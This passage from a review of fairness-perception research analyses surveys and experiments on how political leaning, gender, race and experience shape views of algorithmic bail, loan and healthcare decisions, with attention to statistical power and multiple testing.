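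One apparent difference between the fields may come from the wording. When asked who should be responsible for an unfair recruitment system, the computing students mostly blamed the team that developed it, while the law respondents most often blamed the company using it. But the computing students had to imagine helping to build the system, while the law respondents read that a company had developed it.

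### Education and attitudes to AI in general

Education seems to predict what people think of AI as a decision-maker. *Who is the fairest of them all?* (Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults. Most assumed that AI makes fairer decisions than humans, but views varied with age and level of education.

An opinion of this kind, like the answers to Pierson's question about human judges, does not settle a fairness trade-off. Level of education is also a poor measure of technical training, since a historian and a programmer may have the same level. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, level of education did not significantly predict answers to the question about fairness and performance.

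In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Of these, 99 were about AI in general and only 18 were about automated decision-making. They found that the effects of traits such as age, gender and education vary with the social context and the type of AI. A link between education and optimism about AI is therefore weak evidence of which fairness criterion educated people would choose.

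### Selection, teaching and understanding

If computing students or practitioners do hold different views, there are at least three possible explanations. People with certain views may be more likely to choose the field, in which case recruiting different people could reduce the difference. The courses may change students' views, and changing the curriculum could then reduce it. Or training may help people understand the question, in which case the public might answer differently after a better explanation.

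The large share of liberals among the practitioners is consistent with selection into the field, because many people form their politics before they choose a career. But work can also change people's politics, and liberal practitioners may simply have been more willing to answer the survey. To measure selection, researchers could survey students of several subjects in their first week at university and again in their final year. University teaching could not explain a gap between subjects in the first week. If the gap then grew among students who answered both times, that would point to something that happened during the degree.

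Neither student survey found that previous training in fairness mattered, but only 14 of the law study's 150 respondents had taken a relevant course, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Courses also differ in content, which a yes-or-no question about past training doesn't capture. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to analyse 24 courses on fairness and ethics, and found that fairness was a theme in 10 of the 18 graduate courses and a third of the undergraduate ones.

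Students who choose a course on fairness may already have cared about the subject, so comparing them with other students can't separate the effect of the course from that earlier interest. A lottery for places on an oversubscribed course would solve this problem. Researchers could survey all the applicants a year later and compare those who won a place with those who did not.

How well people understand fairness criteria may also affect their attitudes. Kleanthous and colleagues cite earlier work in which better-educated people understood these criteria better, and people who understood demographic parity better tended to view it more negatively. Someone who does not see why equal error rates could reduce accuracy may assume that a competent developer can achieve both, and might choose fairness because they think it requires no loss of accuracy.

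To test whether differences in understanding explain the gap between fields, a study could give a random half of the respondents in each field a worked example, with counts of correct and mistaken decisions for two groups, before they answer. If the gap were smaller among those who saw the example, differences in understanding would explain part of it. This would isolate the effect of understanding better than comparing only people who pass a comprehension test, since those who pass may also differ in education or interest. With equal numbers from two fields and an initial gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the example closed the gap completely, and about 5,600 to detect that it halved the gap.

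## Which facts about a defendant are fair to use: politics and experience in a bail survey

Political leaning was one of the few traits that clearly predicted answers when Jakesch and colleagues asked people to choose between fairness and performance. It was also the strongest predictor in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, in which Nina Grgić-Hlača, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked people which facts about a defendant an algorithm may fairly use in bail decisions. They began with a small survey in 2020 and published the full study, with new respondents, in 2022.

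### The survey and the regression

In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 329 US residents on Prolific. Respondents imagined reading in a local newspaper that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release before trial. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was fair to base the decision on each of eight facts from ProPublica's COMPAS data: the number of prior offences, the description and degree of the current charge, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race.

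The sample was younger, whiter, more educated and more liberal than the country's population. The researchers made a special effort to recruit conservatives and men, as well as people who had served on a jury, been the victim of a crime or been to prison.

The main regression estimates how the average rating changes with each of ten traits when the other nine stay the same. The traits are age, political leaning, gender, race, education and five kinds of experience, such as having attended a bail hearing. The 329 respondents gave 2,632 ratings, but ratings from the same person are related, because some people give high ratings to everything. The model therefore gives each respondent a personal baseline, without which the estimates would look more precise than they are.

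### Political leaning

The average rating rose by 0.236 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.33) for each step on the five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, which puts the two ends an estimated 0.94 points apart. Judging by the standard errors, ratings from people with the same traits had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so this gap is about one standard deviation. That is large for a survey of this kind, but politics explains only about 8% of the variation that the other traits don't explain. Very conservative respondents were rare, and their average is too imprecise to show whether the rise continues to that end of the scale.

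Grgić-Hlača and colleagues connect the result to earlier research in which conservatives more often attributed crime to individual choices and liberals to social conditions. Someone who sees a juvenile record as the product of a bad neighbourhood and heavy policing has a reason to leave it out of a bail decision. This would fit the separate ratings, where the political difference was largest for the two juvenile facts.

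But liberals also gave lower ratings to the current charge, which is hard to leave out of any bail decision. Some of them may have objected to using an algorithm in court, or to the bail system itself, and rated every fact lower for that reason. Asking whether a human judge may use the same facts would help separate these explanations.

### Why liberals and conservatives rank the facts alike

The researchers ran a second regression with a separate estimate for each fact. The table compares two people at opposite ends of the political scale using this regression. Both are non-white women under 25 with no degree and none of the five experiences.

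| Fact about the defendant | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the current charge | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Degree of the current charge | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Number of prior offences | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Age | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Gender | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Race | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The two columns rank the facts in the same order because ratings vary far more between facts than between respondents. The very liberal respondent's ratings of the charge description and race differ by 4.6 points, while politics changes the rating of any one fact by at most 1.6 points.

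Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of facts that two groups rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1. Eight facts make 28 pairs, so rankings that differ on only one pair give 0.93. Tau was close or equal to 1 for every two political groups compared.

People who rank the facts in the same order can still disagree about which ones are acceptable. The very liberal respondent in the table rates juvenile misdemeanours below the midpoint of 4, while the very conservative one rates them a full point above it. If an oversight board had to remove the three least acceptable facts, its liberal and conservative members would probably choose the same three. They would be more likely to disagree if they also had to decide how many to remove.

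The order holds in other samples. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 American graduates what a tool that predicts reoffending should use. Of these, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Scurich and Monahan (2016), in *Evidence-based sentencing*, asked more than 600 people, weighted to represent the US population, about shorter sentences for groups with a lower risk of reoffending. More than three quarters were open to using age and almost half to using gender, while more than three quarters opposed using race. Support differs greatly between the two studies, perhaps because people can be open to a practice without recommending it.

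Scurich and Monahan found only weak or inconsistent links with political outlook, which seems to conflict with the bail survey. This may be partly because they asked only about age, gender and race. In the bail survey, the political difference averaged 0.17 points per step for those three facts and 0.28 for the five facts about charges and criminal records. Politics may also matter less among the general public than among Prolific users.

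### How to read a null result

Gender, race, education and age had no statistically significant effect on the average rating. Such a result is compatible with no difference, but also with other values in the confidence interval, which is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. For men, the estimate is 0.049 and the standard error is 0.103, so the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25.

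| Comparison | Estimated difference in average rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men and everyone else | Men 0.05 higher | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| People with and without a bachelor's degree | Graduates 0.03 higher | −0.18 to 0.24 |
| White and non-white respondents | White respondents 0.09 lower | −0.32 to 0.13 |
| Ages 65–74 and 18–24 | Older group 0.25 higher | −0.16 to 0.66 |

The next step is to decide how small a difference would still matter and check whether the interval includes it. The average gender gap is unlikely to be much more than a quarter of a point, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence against a gap of 0.36 standard deviations, the median effect in social psychology, but it can't exclude a gap of 0.2. The result for age is much weaker, since the older group could plausibly be more than half a point above the younger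 one.

The comparison by race is a problem because the researchers grouped all non-white respondents together. If Black and Asian respondents held opposite views, those views could cancel out in the combined group. Only 5.8% of the sample, or about 19 people, were Black, so even a direct comparison of Black respondents with everyone else would miss a gap of half a standard deviation more than 40% of the time.

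The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (0.5 standard deviations) for groups that made up at least 15% of respondents, and a large difference (0.8) for groups that made up at least 5%. They argued that smaller differences may not matter in practice, but a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations can still change the result of a vote.

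A p-value alone is a poor guide to how large a difference a null result rules out. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) examines how people react when equally accurate models make different predictions for the same person. Its p-values for differences in initial fairness ratings were 0.82 for gender and 0.33 for education. A p-value of 0.82 can come from a large survey that rules out all but tiny differences, or from a survey too small to rule out big ones.

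An average can also hide differences in opposite directions. Men rated the charge description 0.30 points less fair to use than everyone else did, but rated race 0.27 points fairer. The average difference across all eight facts is close to zero.

### Juvenile records, race and bail hearings

The separate ratings produced three significant results for traits other than politics. Men rated the use of race 0.267 points fairer than other respondents did, a difference in the same direction as Pierson's gap on the race question. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points less fair.

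With nine traits and eight facts, however, the researchers ran 72 tests, and chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the 5% level. They reported no correction for this. None of the three results would pass the strict Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at about 0.0007, because the smallest of their p-values is about 0.003. The politics result is harder to attribute to chance, because politics was significant for seven of the eight facts and chance would produce fewer than one.

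White respondents rated juvenile felonies 0.41 points less fair to use than non-white respondents did. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reported this as a weakly significant difference in an earlier draft of the paper but dropped the claim in the published version. The estimate was the same, but a change in the model had raised its standard error from 0.204 to 0.220 and the p-value from about 0.04 to 0.06. The evidence had hardly changed, and given the number of tests, it was suggestive at best in both versions.

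The result for bail hearings deserves more attention than the number of tests alone would justify, because it fits an earlier finding. In the 2020 survey, people who had attended a hearing also gave lower ratings, by 0.42 points on average across all the facts. In the later survey, their ratings were 0.26 points lower on average. That difference just missed significance, but its interval, from −0.55 to 0.03, includes the earlier estimate.

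It is harder to tell how attending a bail hearing affects people's views. Only about 48 respondents had attended one, and the researchers did not ask whether they were there as a defendant, a victim or a lawyer. Someone at a hearing might learn that juvenile records are often confidential and decide that courts should not use them. A former defendant might object because using these records could have harmed them. Or people who attend bail hearings may already have had different views. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people about their role and, if possible, survey the same people before and after they observe a hearing.

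### What changed between 2020 and 2022

The 2020 survey covered 203 Mechanical Turk workers and, because of a data collection problem, only seven of the eight facts. Its estimate for politics was 0.237 points per step, almost identical to the later estimate of 0.236. This unusually close agreement between surveys on different platforms makes the political difference the project's best-supported result.

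The gender gap did not reappear. Men's ratings were 0.42 points higher on average in 2020 (p < 0.001), but only 0.05 points higher in the later survey (interval −0.15 to 0.25). If the true gap were the same in both surveys, estimates this far apart would occur at most about one time in 40. The missing fact does not explain the change, because leaving prior offences out of the later survey raises its estimate only to 0.06. The platform, the year or the mix of respondents might explain it, and the first estimate may also have been too high by chance.

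In the 2020 survey, respondents' age, gender and race also predicted how fair they thought it was to use those same traits. The later survey found no support for this. The gender result nevertheless appears in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review by Christopher Starke and colleagues, which cites the 2020 survey and Pierson's study as two in which women opposed the use of gender more strongly than men did.

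When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues removed politics from the 2022 model, age became significant, at 0.086 points per age bracket (p = 0.045). Older respondents seem to give slightly higher ratings, partly because they are more conservative. The 0.086 figure is better for comparing a young design team's views with those of older people.

### Six kinds of decision

A study of bail might miss differences that appear in other kinds of decisions. For a thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) asked similar questions about bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Albach recruited 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers in all. Each respondent to the main surveys rated the fairness of using each fact in one kind of decision, from "very unfair" to "very fair", and judged properties of those facts, such as whether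 they were reliable or private.

Later work summarises the demographic results as 21 significant associations out of 4,536. Only 504 of those tests concern fairness (nine demographic variables for each of 56 facts), and five of them were significant. Black respondents were more likely to call four facts fair to use: current charges for bail, health history for hospital care, and income and employment for loans. People with more education were more likely to accept the use of gender in loan decisions. The other 16 associations concern the properties. No association with respondents' gender was significant.

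Whether 21 is many or few depends on the correction for multiple tests. Albach used Bonferroni-corrected confidence intervals but did not state how many tests the correction covered.

| Correction | False positives to expect in 4,536 tests |
|---|---|
| None | About 227 |
| For the nine variables in each regression | About 25 |
| For all 4,536 tests | 0.05 |

If the correction covered only the nine variables in each regression, 21 significant results are about what chance would produce. If it covered all the tests, almost none of the 21 should be due to chance. Albach calculated the intervals from a million resamples, which hints that the correction covered all the tests, since correcting for nine would need far fewer.

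All 21 associations were positive, though false positives from a test that works properly should be positive and negative about equally often. Albach suggests that negative associations may have been harder to detect because few respondents rejected some of the facts or said that those facts lacked a given property. If so, the pattern comes partly from the method rather than from people's opinions.

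A strict correction also makes real differences easy to miss. Each kind of decision had only about 19 to 34 Black respondents. With a correction for all 4,536 tests, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a racial difference only if it were about one standard deviation or larger. There could therefore be moderate racial differences in all six settings, even though the study found few associations.

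Albach also drew too strong a conclusion from a null result. In a pilot with 50 people, some read about decisions made by "machine learning computer programs" and others about the same decisions made by humans. The two groups' ratings of 16 facts did not differ significantly, and Albach concluded that mentioning machine learning has no effect. But with 25 people in each group and a correction for 16 comparisons, the pilot would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations more often than not. It is therefore weak evidence on whether liberals in the bail survey objected to the algorithm or to the facts.

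### An acceptable input is not a trade-off

The fairness questions asked by Albach and by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not mention any drawback of excluding a fact about a defendant. A respondent could reject the use of age without learning that the algorithm would then make more mistakes, or that it might detain more people who would not reoffend. In Pierson's course question, by contrast, respondents knew that using gender improved accuracy.

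When a question doesn't say how much a fact improves accuracy, respondents have to guess, and their guesses seem to affect their answers. Albach could predict with 82% accuracy whether someone would call a fact fair or unfair from that person's ratings of its properties. In most settings, the best single predictor was whether the person thought the fact was relevant or made decisions more accurate. A liberal and a conservative who disagree about whether it is fair to use juvenile misdemeanours may therefore disagree about how well these predict reoffending, and might give the same answer if they had the same figures. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found in 2018 that support for using race rises when respondents learn that it improves accuracy.

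Views about inputs also do not show which fairness criterion a person prefers. Refusing to let an algorithm use race is a demand for equal treatment, but correcting unequal false positive rates often requires using race to set different cut-offs for different groups. Liberals gave race the lowest ratings in the bail survey. If they also want Black and white defendants to face equal risks of wrongful detention, they may have to let the algorithm use race.

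## Accuracy against equal impact: a 2025 experiment on loans, insurance and healthcare

Unlike the bail surveys, Mourali and colleagues' experiment included the drawback of each option. In August 2023, they asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms. The equal treatment algorithm leaves out group membership and is more accurate, while the equal impact algorithm evens out mistakes between groups but makes more mistakes overall. Women, Black respondents and Democrats chose equal impact more often than men, white respondents and Republicans did. A smaller second study with clearer questions found the same gaps by gender and party.

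### Twelve choices between two algorithms

Each respondent made four choices about a bank's loans, four about insurance and four about healthcare. They read a short description of the two algorithms, then a table of seven attributes whose levels a computer picked at random. This is one of the loan tables, slightly shortened, with the other levels each attribute could take.

| Attribute | What the respondent read | Other possible levels |
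|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the equal treatment algorithm | 90% | 80%, 70% |
| Accuracy of the equal impact algorithm | 80% | 5 or 20 points below equal treatment |
| Group that equal treatment disadvantages | Women | People of colour, people with disabilities |
| Degree of disadvantage | Women are "20% more likely to be misclassified than men" | 5%, 10% |
| Consequences of being denied a loan | Severe, such as eviction | Moderate |
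| Supply of loans | Abundant | Scarce |
| Algorithm in use now | Equal impact | Equal treatment, neither |

The respondent then chose which algorithm the company should use in future.

The degree of disadvantage can mean two different things. Suppose there are as many men as women, and the equal treatment algorithm misclassifies 10% of them overall. If "20% more likely" is a ratio, it misclassifies 10.9% of women and 9.1% of men, a gap of less than two percentage points. If it means 20 percentage points, it misclassifies 20% of women and no men. The table also doesn't show which kind of mistake the algorithm makes. A misclassified woman might be denied a loan she would have repaid, or given one she can't repay. Mourali and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not have understood what the percentages meant in practice, which is why they ran the second study.

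### How much accuracy people would give up

*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual measures for experiments of this kind. A marginal mean is how often people choose an option with a given level of one attribute, averaged over the levels of all the other attributes. An average marginal component effect is the difference between two marginal means.

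Equal impact won 53.5% of the 23,700 choices. The table gives its marginal means for the two attributes that mattered most.

| Attribute | 5 | 10 | 20 | Effect of going from 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost under equal impact (points) | 65% | 56% | 39% | −25 points |
| Disadvantage under equal treatment (%) | 47% | 53% | 61% | +14 points |

The first effect is 25 points rather than 26 because of rounding. No other attribute moved choices by more than four points. Respondents were slightly more likely to choose equal impact when the disadvantaged group was people of colour rather than women, and when the consequences were severe. Whether the loan or treatment was scarce made no difference.

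On average, people accepted a small loss of accuracy for more equal errors but rejected a large one. An extra point of accuracy loss changed almost twice as many choices as an extra point of disadvantage. This doesn't show that people care twice as much about accuracy, because the two points measure different things. Lost accuracy means more mistakes among all applicants, while the disadvantage is a difference between two groups, which respondents could interpret in two ways.

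The true effects may be larger. When Clayton and colleagues gave people the same conjoint choice twice within a few minutes, only about 75% picked the same option both times, which implies that about 15% of answers don't match the person's real preference. Such errors pull marginal means towards 50%. Subtracting the error rate from a marginal mean and dividing the result by one minus twice the error rate corrects for this. With an error rate of 15%, the 65% becomes 71%, the 39% becomes 34%, and the effect of accuracy grows from 25 points to 36. Mourali and colleagues did not repeat any choices, so the error rate among their respondents is unknown.

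### Gender, race, age and party

The estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 62% for women and 49% for men. It was 66% for Black respondents and 54% for white respondents. The widest gap was between Democrats, at 66%, and Republicans, at 33%, with independents at 54%.

These percentages exaggerate the gaps in people's actual choices. The statistical model gives each respondent a personal baseline, as in the bail survey, and the percentages apply to someone with an average baseline. A person who almost always picks the same algorithm would probably do so whatever their gender, so including such people shrinks the gaps. If baselines varied as much as in the second study, women would have chosen equal impact about 57% of the time and men about 49%, a gap of 8 points instead of 13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about 19 points instead of 33.

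Age made no detectable difference. If support changes steadily with age, the estimate is precise enough that a gap of much more than 8 points between people 40 years apart is unlikely. The lack of other significant racial differences is much weaker evidence that none exist. Only 85 respondents were Hispanic, and a gap between Hispanic and white respondents as large as the one between Black and white respondents would have reached significance only about half the time.

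### How much of the gender and race gaps could be party?

Mourali and colleagues fitted a separate model for each trait, so their gender gap includes any part that arises because women are more often Democrats. To see how large that part could be, suppose that only party matters, and everyone chooses equal impact with the probability for their party. The party shares come from Nadeem (2026), in *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, which reports an annual probability survey by Pew Research Center. In 2023, 52% of women were Democrats or leaned that way, 8% leaned neither way and 40% were Republicans or leaned that way. Their expected support for equal impact is therefore

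0.52 × 66% + 0.08 × 54% + 0.40 × 33% = 52%

| Group | Democratic | Neither | Republican | Support expected from party alone | Support in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 8% | 40% | 52% | 62% |
| Men | 42% | 8% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| Black adults | 77% | 9% | 14% | 60% | 66% |
| White adults | 39% | 6% | 55% | 47% | 54% |

The difference in party affiliation between men and women would by itself produce a gender gap of 3 points, but the experiment found a gap of 13. Most of the gender gap would therefore probably remain after adjusting for party.

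Party differences might explain the whole racial gap. Party alone would produce a gap of 13 points between Black and white respondents, compared with 12 in the experiment. But this calculation assumes that party matters as much among Black Americans as in the whole sample. If Black Democrats and Black Republicans hold similar views on this question, race has an influence that party can't account for. A model that included gender, race and party together would give a better answer, and Mourali and colleagues have published the data needed to fit one.

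The adjusted gap is more useful for some decisions. If nearly all of a company's current developers and new recruits are liberal, hiring more women would shift the team's views by an amount closer to the adjusted gap than to the unadjusted one.

The sample's party mix also affects the overall result. Prolific, which supplied the respondents, matches its standard representative sample to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, but not on party. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compared a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found that Prolific's respondents were more liberal and more educated. If the experiment's sample had matched the 2023 national party shares, overall support for equal impact would have been between 50% and 52%, depending on whether people who lean towards a party count as members or as independents. The small majority for equal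 impact may therefore be due to too many Democrats in the sample.

### What Republicans objected to

Mourali and colleagues describe the parties as divided between equal impact and accuracy, but their results suggest that Republicans may care about accuracy no more than Democrats do, and care less about unequal errors. Losing accuracy reduced support for equal impact by similar amounts in both parties. Only the degree of disadvantage had a significantly different effect between the parties, and it moved Republicans less. This evidence is not strong, because comparisons of effects between subgroups have low statistical power, a problem that *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) sets out to address.

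Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose equal impact at every level of every attribute, but the component effects were similar in both parties, so comparing only those effects would miss the difference. In *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) warn against using component effects to compare subgroups' preferences, because the apparent difference can change size or even direction with the choice of baseline level. They recommend comparing marginal means.

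By that measure, the reported results do not support Mourali and colleagues' claim, in the paper's discussion, that conservatives preferred equal impact when the inequality was large enough. Republicans preferred equal treatment at every level of every attribute, including the largest disadvantage, except that they were evenly split when equal impact was only 5 points less accurate. That split is an average over small and large disadvantages, so Republicans may well have favoured equal impact when the accuracy loss was 5 points and the disadvantage was 20%, but the paper gives no figure for this combination.

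It is also unclear whether Republicans were favoring accuracy or equal treatment itself. The more accurate algorithm was always the one that ignored group membership, so someone who objects on principle to adjusting for race or gender would make the same choices as someone who wants fewer mistakes. A version in which both algorithms are equally accurate would help tell these people apart.

### The second study: loans in concrete numbers

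In the second study, 594 American adults on Prolific chose between two loan algorithms. To take part, they had to answer three comprehension questions correctly within two attempts. The equal treatment algorithm classified 90 of every 100 applicants correctly. In the version with the largest disparity, it wrongly denied loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal impact algorithm wrongly denied 15 of every 100 in both groups. Each respondent made five choices, in which the equal impact algorithm was 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 percentage points less accurate. The equal treatment algorithm's disparity between men and women was 4, 10 or 20 percentage points, and each respondent saw the same disparity in all five choices.

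Mourali and colleagues left the 20-point accuracy loss out of their main analysis because of a misprint. Some respondents read that the equal treatment algorithm wrongly denied loans to 917% of a group, instead of 17%. The table shows the results for the other four levels. The middle column gives the published probabilities, which again apply to someone with an average baseline. The last column converts them to approximate shares of all choices, which the first study's marginal means also measure.

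| Accuracy lost under equal impact | Probability for a person with an average baseline | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 83% | 71% |
| 5 points | 68% | 61% |
| 10 points | 38% | 43% |
| 15 points | 15% | 27% |

Support for equal impact fell by about 18 points when the accuracy loss rose from 5 to 10 points, compared with 9 in the first study. The concrete numbers may have made the loss easier to grasp. Participants may also have paid more attention to the accuracy of equal impact because it was the only thing that changed between choices. Support again rose with the disparity, from a probability of 29% at 4 points to 73% at 20 points.

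These figures come from a model in which losing accuracy has the same effect on the odds whatever the disparity. A model that let this effect vary with disparity fitted the data significantly better (p = 0.001). Mourali and colleagues kept the simpler model because only one of the six interaction terms was significant and because it scored better on a criterion that penalises complexity. Support at particular combinations of accuracy and disparity could therefore differ from what the simpler model predicts.

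With as many qualified women as qualified men, both algorithms wrongly deny loans to 15% of qualified applicants on average, so all the extra mistakes under equal impact must be loans to people who won't repay, which lose the bank money. The survey told respondents that accuracy affects the bank's profits, and one comprehension question tested whether they understood this. Some may have been willing to let a bank lose money but would be less willing to accept mistaken diagnoses in a hospital.

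### Were women protecting women?

The party results were similar to those in the first study, with probabilities of 66% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans, although independents were now closer to Republicans, at 41%. The gender gap was wider, with probabilities of 60% for women and 36% for men. But gender accounted for only about 4% of the variation in respondents' baselines, because people of the same gender differed so much from one another.

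One possible reason for the wider gap is that women were now always the disadvantaged group, and respondents had to confirm this in a comprehension question before continuing. With the largest disparity, switching to equal impact lowers a qualified woman's risk of a wrongful denial from 25% to 15% and raises a qualified man's from 5% to 15%, so women who chose equal impact and men who chose equal treatment were both favouring their own gender. The wider gap could also be due to chance. The odds ratio between women and men was 1.7 in the first study and 2.6 in the second. If the true ratio were the same in both, estimates at least this far apart would occur about one time in ten.

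The first study is better for testing self-interest, because women were the disadvantaged group in only about a third of the choices. If women favoured equal impact more than men did only when it helped women, the 13-point average gender gap would require a gap of about 39 points in those choices, wider than the one between Democrats and Republicans. It seems more likely that women also favoured equal impact somewhat more than men did when the disadvantaged group was people of colour or people with disabilities. That would fit Pierson's race question, on which women gave more weight to reducing racial disparities. Mourali and colleagues did not report the gender gap separately for each disadvantaged group, but their data would allow it.

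This result is harder to reconcile with the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, in which men and women hardly differed. But the question in that survey did not specify a disadvantaged group, and the gender gap may depend on respondents knowing who would be treated worse.

### Do beliefs about justice explain the gaps?

After making their choices, respondents in both studies rated 12 statements about what makes a society fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover four principles, and *Basic Social Justice Orientations (BSJO) Scale* gives an example of each. The table shows how the odds of choosing equal impact change with each extra point of agreement.

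| Principle | A society is fair when... | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | everyone has the same income and wealth | × 1.70 | × 1.92 |
| Need | it looks after the poor, whatever they contribute | × 2.24 | × 2.30 |
| Merit (the scale's "equity") | hard workers earn more | × 0.56 | × 0.40 |
| Entitlement | people from high-status families have privileges | × 0.56 | × 0.33 |

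Beliefs like these could explain the gender gap if women and men hold them to different degrees, but a single belief could explain all of it only if the difference were large. In the first study, women's odds of choosing equal impact were 1.70 times men's, and one extra point on the five-point equality scale raised the odds by the same factor. To account for the whole gap through equality alone, women would need to score a full point higher than men. For need, the difference would have to be about two thirds of a point. Smaller differences in several beliefs could together explain the gap, but Mourali and colleagues did not fit a model that included both gender and beliefs.

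Even if the gap disappeared in such a model, people's choices might have shaped their stated beliefs rather than the reverse. Someone who has just chosen an "equal impact" algorithm several times may agree more readily that equality makes a society fair, to be consistent. The beliefs are also related to political attitudes, as Liebig, Hülle and May (2016) expected and found when they validated the scale. Belief in equality may therefore add little to party as an explanation of why Democrats choose equal impact.

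The result for need is more informative. Helping the poor has no obvious connection with equal error rates, yet support for it predicted choices about as well as support for equality did. This suggests that respondents were not just matching the word "equal" in the statements to the name of the algorithm. They may have thought of equal impact as help for people who are worse off. Measuring beliefs several weeks before the choices would reduce the pressure to answer consistently, but it would not separate beliefs from politics.

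The result for merit is the hardest of the four to interpret. People who believed more strongly in merit were more likely to choose equal treatment, even though, in the second study's largest disparity, it wrongly denied loans to qualified women five times as often as to qualified men. Someone who thinks rewards should follow effort could reasonably object to that. Perhaps they thought merit requires the same rule for everyone, even if the rule overlooks more of the women who deserve a loan. Equal impact also gave more loans to applicants who had not earned them because they would not repay, and people who believed in merit may have been more reluctant to accept that.

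## Crime, defaults and unequal errors: a 2024 experiment with 9,000 Americans

In the experiment by Mourali and colleagues, one option was always called "equal impact", so respondents could react to the name as well as to the numbers. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, described judges, bank managers and algorithms by their error rates, without such a label, and left respondents to notice whether the errors were unequal. Respondents gave little weight to equality between groups. Democrats and Republicans weighed the numbers similarly but differed more over whether a human or an algorithm should decide.

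### Ten pairs of decision-makers

The survey ran from May to July 2022. Qualtrics, a survey company, supplied 9,030 American adults from an opt-in panel, matched to the census on gender, age, region, race, income and education. Participants had to pass two attention checks. About half read about judges or algorithms that decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial, and the rest read about bank managers or algorithms that decide on loans.

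Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers. Depending on a random draw, the pairs contained two humans, two algorithms or one of each. A table gave three percentages for each decision-maker:

- the crime rate, meaning the share of defendants who commit a crime after the decision-maker mistakenly releases them, or the share of borrowers who default
- the false positive rate for white people (low-risk defendants wrongly jailed, or low-risk applicants wrongly refused)
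- the same rate for minority defendants or applicants.

A computer drew every number at random, from 10 to 50 in the crime scenario and from 0 to 10 in the loan scenario. Respondents chose the decision-maker they preferred and rated each from 1 to 7. Beforehand, they read that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about fairness and racial discrimination. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two false positive rates, but the table did not show this gap, so respondents had to subtract one rate from the other to find it.

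### What a smaller gap was worth

The next table shows how much each measure reduced the probability that respondents chose a decision-maker, in percentage points. The full range is 40 points in the crime scenario and 10 in the loan scenario.

| Measure | Crime: per extra point | Crime: full range | Loans: per extra point | Loans: full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 44 | 4.3 | 43 |
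| False positive rate, minority | 0.8 | 32 | 3.6 | 36 |
| False positive rate, white | 0.6 | 24 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Gap between the two rates | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

In the crime scenario, removing a 20-point gap raised the probability of being chosen by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. Cutting both false positive rates by one point raised it by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. Respondents therefore valued removing the gap about as much as cutting both rates by 4/1.4 = 2.9 points. The published coefficient for the gap has only one significant digit, so from rounding alone the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.6 points.

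The gap cannot change while both rates stay the same, so its coefficient is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a decision-maker wrongly jails 20% of low-risk white defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants. The decision-maker could make the rates equal in several ways, and the coefficients predict very different reactions to them.

| Change | Effect of white rate | Effect of minority rate | Effect of smaller gap | Total |
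|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the minority rate to 20% | 0 | +16 | +4 | +20 |
| Move both rates to 30% | −6 | +8 | +4 | +6 |
| Raise the white rate to 40% | −12 | 0 | +4 | −8 |

Respondents would reject equality achieved only by jailing more innocent white defendants. They would accept moving both rates to 30%, even if the crime rate rose by up to about 5 points (6/1.1). Bansak and Paulson conclude that fairness was the lowest priority, which is correct if fairness means only the gap between the two rates. But people who dislike errors against minorities will often support equalising the rates for that reason, and the regression attributes this support to the minority rate.

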